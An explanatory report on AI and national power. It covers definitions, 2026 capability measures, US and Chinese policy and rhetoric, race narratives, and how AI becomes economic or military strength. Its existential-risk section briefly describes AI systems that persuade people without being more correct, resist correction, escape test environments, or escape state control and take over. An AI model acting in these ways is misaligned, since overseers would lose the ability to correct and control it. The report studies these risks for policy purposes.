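# Artificial intelligence, national power and existential risk: the strategic arguments

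## What do strategists mean by national power, superintelligence and existential risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would ordinarily do by thinking, such as translating a text, writing a computer program or identifying a vehicle in a satellite photograph. For most of its history it was a concern of universities and firms, but governments now also treat it as a source of national strength. In a growing literature, officials, scholars of international relations and computer scientists examine how AI will affect humanity and the balance of power between states. Much of this literature relies on the terms national power, superintelligence and existential risk. Writers use all three loosely, which causes many of their disagreements.

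### National power

Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a study for the US Army, define national power as "a country's capacity to pursue strategic goals through purposeful action". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Note 1-18, Strategy* (2018) sorts the resources and abilities a state can use into four instruments, known as DIME. The diplomatic instrument secures agreements with other states and groups. The informational instrument creates, exploits and disrupts knowledge so that one side knows more than the other. The military instrument applies force, threatens it, or equips somebody else to apply it. The economic instrument works through trade, finance and aid, but it can also hurt the state that uses it because economies are so entangled. A longer American list adds finance, intelligence, law and development.

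Neither list includes technology as a separate item. On this view, a new technology matters through its effect on diplomacy, information, arms and wealth. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, keep these four instruments but assume that AI will become a separate one, over which states will compete directly.

Counting a country's resources is not enough to measure its power. Tellis and colleagues note that some indexes ranked the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq fought a war to no effect. They propose also assessing how well a state and its society turn people, capital and technology into usable power. They treat military capability as the final measure of success, as might be expected in a study funded by the US Army, but this ability to convert resources matters for other instruments of power too.

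Coal and steam show how a technology changes national power, and how long the change can take. The steam engine turned coal into motion, which made coalfields a new kind of national asset. Tellis and colleagues reproduce a table that lists the leading powers since medieval Genoa and the industries each dominated. For Britain after 1816, these were textiles, iron, steam and rail. The reasoning behind the table is that a country that leads in a new industry grows rich early, often finds military uses for its inventions, and can then hold off challengers.

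The economic record fits this story less neatly. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, finds that steam matched water as a source of power in Britain only in 1830, when engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. Early engines wasted fuel. Those in use before Watt burned about 30 pounds of coal for work that his engine did on 12.5. Higher pressure cut the figure to 5 by the middle of the nineteenth century and to 2 by the early twentieth. The journal version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak effect on growth about a hundred years after Watt's invention. In the table, Britain is already the leading power from 1714 because of its plantations and overseas trade, so steam can at most have kept it there and widened its lead.

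A *general-purpose technology* is one that comes into use across the whole economy and improves many other technologies. Steam and electricity are standard examples. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into ordinary use by firms, armies and governments, as distinct from its invention. Crafts puts the delay between first use and major effect on growth at about 80 years for steam in Britain and about 40 for electricity in the United States, and judges that computers affected growth sooner than either. The delays seem to be shrinking, though three cases are too few to establish a trend. The pace also varied among uses of steam. Railways began in earnest in 1830, and by 1855 they had absorbed capital equal to 30 per cent of a year's national output.

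### Making a frontier model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is built on a neural network, a vast set of adjustable numbers ("weights") that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers collect an enormous quantity of text, images and computer code and have the network predict parts of it. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions, so nobody writes down the rules by which the model answers. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

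The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. In post-training, developers reward answers that people prefer or, for tasks such as mathematics and code, that a program confirms are correct. They may then connect the model to a web browser, a memory and a computer of its own, which makes it an *agent*, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. Many recent models also work through a problem at length before they answer, so running them takes a lot of computing power, as training does.

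Clancy and Naugle list the inputs to AI as chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers. Advanced chips supply *compute*, the processing power that trains and runs the models. The chips need electricity, and cooling them takes water. The network learns from data. Skilled workers matter because better methods get the same result from less compute, and so far it is mostly people who find those methods. Clancy and Naugle stress that a shortage of any one input limits the value of the others. For example, a country can buy chips for years but lack the electricity to run them.

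These inputs are unevenly spread. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the United States' share of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters at about 75 per cent as of May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent. Talent is more evenly spread. The United States attracts the most gifted researchers, but China trains close to half of those in the top tier. Segal also points out that the American share of computing is largely in private hands. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. A country's stock of chips is therefore a resource in Tellis and colleagues' sense, and the government's ability to turn it into power depends on its dealings with a handful of companies.

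Countries without such resources have two options, though neither is certain to work. One is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. This spreads existing capability but does not by itself advance the frontier. The other is to let others build the frontier models and concentrate on using them well. Segal finds that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to do this, but he doubts it will work if the most advanced systems start to improve themselves.

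### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI works in one domain. A chess program, for example, may beat every grandmaster but be useless for anything else. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence*, which remains hypothetical, is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Segal's definition is less demanding. It requires only that the AI surpass human intelligence across all fields, so it would include a system slightly better than the best human expert in every subject.

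Definitions of AGI vary even more, and this alone can put two authors' dates decades apart. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose estimates gave AI an even chance of outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047. They also cite "Artificial general intelligence is already here", an essay that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published in October 2023. Hardly anyone in 2023 thought that a chatbot outperformed people on nearly all tasks, so anyone who says AGI had arrived by then has to mean something closer to breadth, a single system that can do a passable job on almost any subject. Two people using these different definitions could agree on which questions a model gets right and still date AGI to 2023 and 2047.

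Two strategists disagree about facts when they name the same achievement, say a month-long research project that an AI completes unaided, but expect it in different years. Such disagreements are also common. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates of the time until AGI arrives have fallen quickly and that many people now expect it within a decade. According to Segal, many leaders of frontier AI companies believe that models will keep improving predictably as developers add compute and data. If they are right, he writes, superintelligence could come within three to five years, but other researchers are more sceptical. Part of the dispute is over whether AI will take over the research that improves AI and so set off an *intelligence explosion*, a burst of rapid, self-reinforcing progress.

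### Where the systems stand in October 2026

Recent AI models have become too capable for some of the tests used to measure them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) it put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. METR later put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks cannot measure reliably above that length. The 16-hour figure is therefore a lower bound, and it is already old by the standards of the field. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from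 many tests into a Capabilities Index. Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) show the best score rising from about 126 with GPT-4 to 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The hardest tier of Epoch's FrontierMath problems no longer distinguishes between models. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Astra had reached 97.6 per cent on a corrected set. These results are strong evidence of rapid progress on well-specified problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about ordinary work, where instructions are vague and information is missing. A hospital or an army would also not leave a system unsupervised if it succeeded only half the time.

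### Existential risk

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. An argument that AI could cause one of these is not automatically an argument that it could cause the other. In the case of AI, *loss of control* means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the systems. If that became permanent, people might go on living, even comfortably, with no say in what happened to them. It could also lead to extinction, if the systems used the resources people need to survive for something else. Even if every AI system followed its instructions, somebody could cause extinction by using one to design a pathogen.

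Loss of control must also be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. An agent that escapes a test environment and is back under control the next day has caused only an incident, though possibly a serious one. People could also lose control without a dramatic escape, by handing over one decision after another until they could not take them back. A dictatorship that relied on obedient machines would be a different case, because a few humans could still switch the machines off.

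Worries about losing control of AI usually start from *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. For example, a model that learns from human approval can become better at convincing people that its answers are right without getting more of them right. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system and becomes dangerous only if the system can also defeat attempts to correct it and has access to important systems or resources. Experts disagree widely about whether those conditions will ever occur together, with some regarding the severe scenarios as implausible and others treating extinction as a serious possibility.

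Rivalry between states affects these risks through the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke them to respond. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side has to guess how far ahead the other is. A data centre built to defend a country's networks also looks, from abroad, much like one built to attack another country's. Rendall and colleagues fear that the prospect of a decisive lead would make the dilemma acute. A state with such a lead could place itself above all others in a world that has never had a world government, and if the superintelligence escaped that state's control, it could take that position instead.

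### The three claims

Strategists claim that AI decides national strength, so the countries that lead in inventing it or in spreading its use will be the strong ones, whatever their other advantages. They also claim that AI will surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and many add that this will happen soon enough that present governments have to plan for it. Their third claim is that AI may replace or endanger humans, either because states and firms stop needing what people do or because people lose control of the machines. A government that acts on the first claim assumes it will keep control of the technology, which the third claim puts in doubt.

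## What have political leaders said about AI and national strength, and do their policies match?

The best-known statement of the claim that AI decides which nations are strong comes from Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, who gave a televised lesson to schoolchildren on 1 September 2017. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) put the expected audience at more than a million. Putin told them that AI was the future of all mankind and that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that some excitable outlets reported the remark as a Russian plan to take over the world.

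The rest of Putin's answer hardly fits that reading. GantNews reported that he did not want any one "pair of hands" to gain a monopoly on AI. He promised that if Russia came to lead in AI, it would share the technology as it shares nuclear technology. That makes the offer a limited one, since Russia sells reactors abroad but does not share its warhead designs.

Putin barely explained why the leader in AI would rule. He came closest when he predicted, according to SBS's *Putin* (2017), that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender. This covers only one military use of AI, and it is doubtful that a country that still had nuclear missiles would have to surrender because it had lost its drones. Russian policy has not made the country a contender for AI leadership. The government adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, but on Segal's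 figures the United States and China have about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power, and Russia shares the rest with every other country.

### China, Washington and Paris, 2017 to 2025

In July 2017, two months before Putin's lesson, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The State Council said AI would be a new source of economic growth and would also serve defence and public administration. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by Transformer, an online publication on AI policy, dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. Xi Jinping took up the economic argument in October 2018, when he told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, that AI would pull other industries along as the lead goose does a flock.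 At another session, in April 2025, he spoke more about dependence. He said China had to master advanced chips and basic software for itself and steer AI towards practical uses, while guarding against risks it had never faced before.

Xi was describing a general-purpose technology, which adds to national strength by raising productivity in other industries. That claim can be checked, and the history of steam suggests that the gains may be slow. By 2025 he had added a second reason, that a country buying its chips from a rival can lose access to them, and American export controls had given him good grounds for it.

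In the United States, the National Security Commission on AI reported in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and people from the industry made up much of its membership. The commissioners warned that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans", as quoted by Transformer. They regarded technological leadership as the foundation of American economic and military power. They asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal money for research and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking machines. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022, but the money came more slowly. The Pentagon's budget request for AI a little more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

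In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, went much further. Rendall and colleagues quote its recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the American project that built the atomic bomb, to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners had in mind long government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for those companies in the supply of scarce goods. The recommendation depends on the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Without that idea, there would be little reason to hurry to AGI rather than build good AI and use it widely.

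The administration that took office two months later was divided on the premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer reports. Vice President JD Vance left AGI aside when he addressed an international summit on AI in Paris in February 2025. He told the delegates that the AI future would be won by building power stations and chip factories, not by worrying about safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Vance explained how a country gets ahead in AI, but he said less about why getting ahead would make it stronger than other countries, beyond the jobs and productivity that any successful industry brings.

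At the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that his country's spare nuclear power could supply data centres and make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese AI systems. He announced €109 billion in pledged investment, but the largest pledges came from Emirati and Canadian investors, so not all the computing power built in France would be under French control. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister and the summit's co-chair, emphasised India's large pool of skilled workers and its shared computing power, which start-ups could rent cheaply. He also wanted poorer countries to have access to the technology. His government had approved about $1.2 billion over five years for its own AI programme, a modest sum for a country of 1.4 billion people. Both leaders were trying to avoid depending on whoever led in AI, but neither suggested that the leader would rule the rest.

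The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The reason it gives is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. The idea is that firms which build on American chips and software find it costly to switch, so they keep buying them. Transformer quotes David Sacks, then the White House's chief official for AI, as saying that America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

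President Biden's advisers and President Trump's both spoke of a race with China, but they meant different things by winning it. Many of Biden's advisers thought that the first country to reach AGI might keep its lead for good, in which case every advanced chip sold to China was a step towards defeat. For Trump's advisers, winning meant that everyone used American products, so selling chips to China could count as a success. This explains why Trump could speak of a race and still allow Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its H200 chip to Chinese buyers in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Janet Egan and James Sanders object in *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the sales threaten a key American advantage. Rendall and colleagues conclude from the same decision that the American government has not consistently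 behaved as if it were in a race.

Other parts of American policy match the words better. The Action Plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging states from regulating AI and having the government buy more of it, above all for the armed forces. These measures all fit a wish to build and sell AI quickly, but the government's treatment of its own experts does not. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, an office set up to cut federal spending, set out to dismiss all probationary employees. Rendall and colleagues, citing a Vox report, write that this meant losing most of the federal staff who worked on AI.

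### Trump, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, while playing down calls to slow the technology, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote this along with his assurance that the United States leads China and all others. Read literally, the slogan is a tautology. It leaves out what winning consists of and why the losers could not catch up later, and his own officials and their predecessors disagreed on those points.

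On 29 September Trump issued an executive order on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, together with an accord between the White House and the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Six companies signed the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that their commitments were voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that fails to meet them does not break the law by doing so.

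Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to oversee federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) identified its head as Clayton, a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission and had become director of national intelligence that August. In the announcement, reproduced in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump told the Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans. He wrote that many people consider super intelligence bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. The other members include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the director of the federal personnel office. In an interview quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton justified haste by saying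 that "the risk of not being first is high", but he did not say what the risk was or what a country would have to be first to do.

The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the proper role of government, so the report is due around the end of January 2027. *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), from a small newsletter called The White Rabbit Report, cites a charter obtained by POLITICO and adds that the Force may extend the deadline. Its subjects include civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for models and overregulation. That is a lot to cover in four months, and the charter includes the dangers of regulating AI as well as those of AI itself.

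The Force's visible work so far has been with the companies. On 3 December 2026 its members met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same day. The administration dismisses calls for a slowdown, but it has asked companies to watch for early signs of the loss of control that those calls were about, although the companies will write the standards and choose the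 auditors themselves.

The Justice Department has also formed a task force, which will be its main point of contact with Clayton's. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate prosecutions for misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals, and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". It also absorbs a unit that, according to The White Rabbit Report, the department had created earlier to challenge state laws on AI. These policies match the administration's stated desire to protect American AI from both foreigners and state legislatures.

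The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported the next morning that at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands. Observers disagree about how much AI contributed to the result. The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) attributed the victory partly to a backlash against large technology companies and data centres. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, but that the result would affect AI policy considerably. He expected Congress to pass a law within months requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models.

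That forecast looks optimistic given the seat count. Hashim's early count gave the Democrats up to 56 senators and 261 representatives, so with four Republicans they could reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Hashim thought Trump might sign a strong bill after all because he hates losing, but The National reported that Trump first responded by reminding Congress of his veto. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) puts more emphasis on oversight, because the Democrats will control committees from January 2027 and can then summon witnesses. Some Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

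The election may affect national strength most through data centres. Voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict them, and Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American capacity. If anything like that happens, American voters will be the main limit on the country's lead in compute. Their leaders have talked about China, while voters have been complaining about electricity prices and the environment.

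### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Americans who describe AI development as a race assume that another country is racing too. China clearly competes in AI, but it is less clear whether its government is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before the United States does, or mainly wants AI used across its economy.

China's official documents favour diffusion. In August 2025 the State Council issued "AI Plus", the country's most comprehensive AI plan. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, though these percentages depend heavily on what officials count as an agent. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the plan, and compares it to Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to bring industries online. China's economic planners, writing in the *People's Daily*, have likened AI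 to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only in a promise to explore paths to it.

The Chinese government's use of its resources fits this too. A serious government attempt at AGI by the American method of training ever larger models on ever more chips would need to gather computing power in one place, and the Chinese government has made no concerted move to do so. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has surrounded AI with the secrecy and controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese scientists also disagree about whether larger models are the way to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, both hold that a system would need a body that can act in the physical world.

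The case that China is racing rests mostly on its companies. Leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they aim to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also called AGI a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba had promised earlier that year to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years, but American companies spend hundreds of billions on data centres. Zhipu has raised roughly $2 billion from investors and its stock-market flotation, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer uses this comparison to argue that Chinese ambitions far exceed Chinese funding.

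Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of the think tank CNAS give the more alarming reading. They argue that the Chinese Communist Party regards AI as central to its strategic competition with the United States and is using every means to get ahead, including the unauthorised distillation of American models. If they are right about the scale of the distillation, China wants strong models badly enough to take them, but copying is better evidence that it is determined to keep up than that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Their colleague Ruby Scanlon says the Chinese government has really pushed a "diffusion agenda".

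Public documents would not reveal a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues limit their judgement to what China says and does in public. A more serious doubt is whether China prefers diffusion or simply lacks the means to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that relying entirely on scale would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital, whereas China has plenty of industry, specialised data and mid-level talent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on chips, not a lack of money. While chips are scarce, China would behave in much the same way whether or not it wanted to race. Its behaviour would differ if chips became plentiful, so Trump's sales of the H200 chip offer a partial test. If the government concentrated those chips in one or two laboratories, that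 would strongly support the view that China wants to race, while their spread among factories, hospitals and shopping apps would weaken it.

The evidence so far suggests that the state puts diffusion first, while some companies pursue AGI as far as their chips and investors allow. That could change quickly because the party can redirect companies when it wishes, but there is no good evidence yet that it has done so.

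### Who made it a race?

If the Chinese government is not sprinting towards superintelligence, Americans may believe it is because American companies and advisers found the idea useful and promoted it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world permanently is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

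Most of the cases come from Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the armed forces, used the same warning to press for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI, and each won large contracts. When California considered a law in 2024 that would have required safety tests on powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would let China take the lead.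 In its submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every request, including one for looser copyright rules for training data, to beating China.

The advisers had different motives. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, traces their ideas in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Researchers worried about AI safety had proposed controlling access to compute to stop anybody from misusing advanced AI. In Triolo's account, this concern narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022 and merged with a fashion in Washington for "choke points", technologies that a rival needs but cannot easily make. Several officials who worked on the 2022 export controls came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre that had developed the case for such controls. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned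 with global catastrophes. Triolo also describes a change of mind by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but by 2025 he was calling for strict controls on chips for China so that democracies would stay ahead.

This evidence shows that many people found the race useful, but not that they invented it. Transformer's own history begins with China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which came before most of the lobbying. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to withhold chips, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell them. Money alone can hardly explain which policy won, because rich companies stood on both sides and the policy has gone back and forth between them.

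The critics also deserve some scrutiny. Transformer's article rests largely on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, so the article and the paper amount to one investigation. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation, since renamed, that paid for some of the work the article criticises. Triolo works as an adviser to companies that do business with China. None of this shows that the critics are wrong, just as Palantir's contracts do not show that Palantir is wrong.

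People who think the rivalry is real can therefore accept nearly all of the charge. Xi has told the Politburo that AI is strategic, Chinese companies build models close to the frontier, and American officials would have to take notice even without lobbyists' advertising. But these facts do not show that China is determined to reach superintelligence first. Even some people who think Chinese AI is dangerous would stop treating it as a race. Remler, in another report summarised by CNAS, argues that the United States should measure the absolute risks of Chinese systems instead of asking who is ahead, because a model that lags behind the best American one can still do serious harm.

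Believing that there is a race can also help start one. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Action Plan came out. Transformer recounts that a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance and complained that it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards.

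## How would AI be turned into economic and military power?

Leaders who talk about winning in AI mostly don't explain how a capable model would make a country stronger. Industrialisation shows that a technology can make countries economically and militarily stronger. In 1790, according to CNAS (2021), China produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods, and Europe and India about a quarter each. By 1900 Europe's share had risen to 62 per cent, while China's had fallen to 6 and India's to less than 2. Military power followed, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. But the change took over a century, and conquest was both a cause and a result of it, because colonial powers could set the terms of trade for the countries they ruled.

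AI would have to go through a similar sequence, and the attempt can fail at any point. A country needs access to compute and a task that a model can do usefully and more cheaply than the alternatives. Firms or armed forces then have to adopt the model and reorganise their work around it, and rivals must be unable to match the result quickly.

### From a capable model to a stronger state

A government that hopes AI will help its shipyards build warships faster needs enough chips and electricity to run the models every day, even if somebody else trained them. An enemy can also attack the supply, and Clancy and Naugle give the example of Iran, which targeted data centres with drones. A country may also have plenty of chips that its government cannot redirect quickly. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring how long a government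 would take to redirect computing power to a national purpose. A country whose chips are scattered among private companies might do worse in a crisis than one with fewer chips that already serve its armed forces.

Compute also adds little to a nation's power without a useful task. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million processors dedicated to AI, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They concede that nobody has yet used output on that scale to change the foundations of a nation's power. They think either the models are not good enough or people have not found the right way to use them.

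A shipyard needs a model that can do particular jobs, such as spotting a bad weld or ordering steel in the right sequence, and skill at one kind of work is a poor guide to skill at another. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe models that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Models have improved since, but a government still has to test them on the work it wants done.

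Jacob Stokes, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), treats cost as a separate condition. He writes that even AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks cost-effectively compared with the other options, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. For the shipyard, the relevant cost is the cost of an approved weld. A model that inspects welds for a tenth of an inspector's wage saves nothing if an inspector has to recheck every weld. Some tasks also require a model to reason at length, which is expensive, so a country could own a model that can do a job but be unable to afford to use it widely.

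Many of the officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed expect the difficulty to lie in adopting AI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Negele and colleagues report that, so far, some surveys of AI agents in offices show signs of higher productivity while others show almost no effect. They add that some firms blame their own disorganised data. A shipyard with forty years of drawings in a dozen formats would probably have the same problem.

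Using AI in one part of a job may do little to speed up the whole. Suppose a warship takes eight years to design and build, including two for design, and AI halves the design time. The ship arrives only one year earlier unless the yard also adds docks and welders or changes how it builds. Early electric factories had a similar problem because their owners replaced the central source of mechanical power with electricity but kept the old layout.

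Rivals may also copy the result, or buy the same software. Even a lasting military advantage does not guarantee that a country gets what it wants. The United States had much better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars.

### Does the inventor or the adopter gain more?

The table of leading powers and their industries, described earlier, supports the view that countries rise by dominating new industries. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, and that these gains arrive slowly as the technology spreads through hundreds of ordinary trades. The country with the most people who can fit the technology to everyday work therefore benefits most. Ding calls the schools, training and professional networks that produce such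 people "skill infrastructure".

Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. He argues that Britain pulled ahead in the first because its many skilled mechanics spread iron machinery across the economy, and that its cotton mills mattered less. In the late nineteenth century German chemists led the world, but the United States overtook Britain after American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through manufacturing. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It never did, and Ding argues that this was because American firms used computers more widely.

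Japan is the most informative case, because the rival theory predicted a change of leader that did not happen. But it is also hard to interpret, since Japan's property and stock markets crashed around 1990 and its growth would have slowed anyway. Three cases provide only limited support for a theory. AI might also break the pattern if models become able to install themselves by cleaning up a firm's data and rewriting its software. A country would then need fewer engineers to spread the technology, and the advantage might move back to whoever had the best models.

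Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese scientist and entrepreneur, made a similar argument in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He wrote that after a breakthrough, the initiative passes from a few elite researchers to many engineers, who apply the breakthrough to one problem after another. American Affairs, a policy journal, considers this perhaps the most influential view of AI in China.

Suppose country A has better AI models than country B. Firms in country A that adopt AI become 20 per cent more productive, but they account for only 20 per cent of the economy, so the country as a whole gains 4 per cent. Country B's weaker models raise productivity by 15 per cent in firms that make up 50 per cent of its economy, for a gain of 7.5 per cent. To match country B without better models, country A would have to raise adoption to 37.5 per cent of its economy.

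The example leaves out the relative size of the two economies. If A's is twice as large as B's, A's 4 per cent gain is worth slightly more than B's 7.5 per cent. It also leaves out who owns the models. If the economies are the same size and B's firms rent their AI from A's companies for a quarter of what they gain, A ends up slightly ahead, with 5.9 per cent against 5.6. B's average gain might also fall as adoption spreads, because the firms with most to gain probably adopt first. Finally, the calculation treats AI as a single improvement. If A's models improve faster every year, the comparison may be out of date within a year.

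To turn higher output into power, a government also has to tax the gain and spend it. The Council on Foreign Relations agrees that the countries with the best models may not benefit most. It gives equal weight to labour markets, public finances, society's readiness for the change, and whether people who lose their jobs can still buy what the economy produces.

Armed forces have their own difficulties adopting AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) applies to AI a theory he developed for earlier military innovations. The theory holds that how fast an innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much it disrupts the organisation adopting it. Costs are lower if the technology is commercial. Disruption is greatest if the innovation changes a force's view of its purpose or threatens the people at the top, such as fighter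 pilots in an air force.

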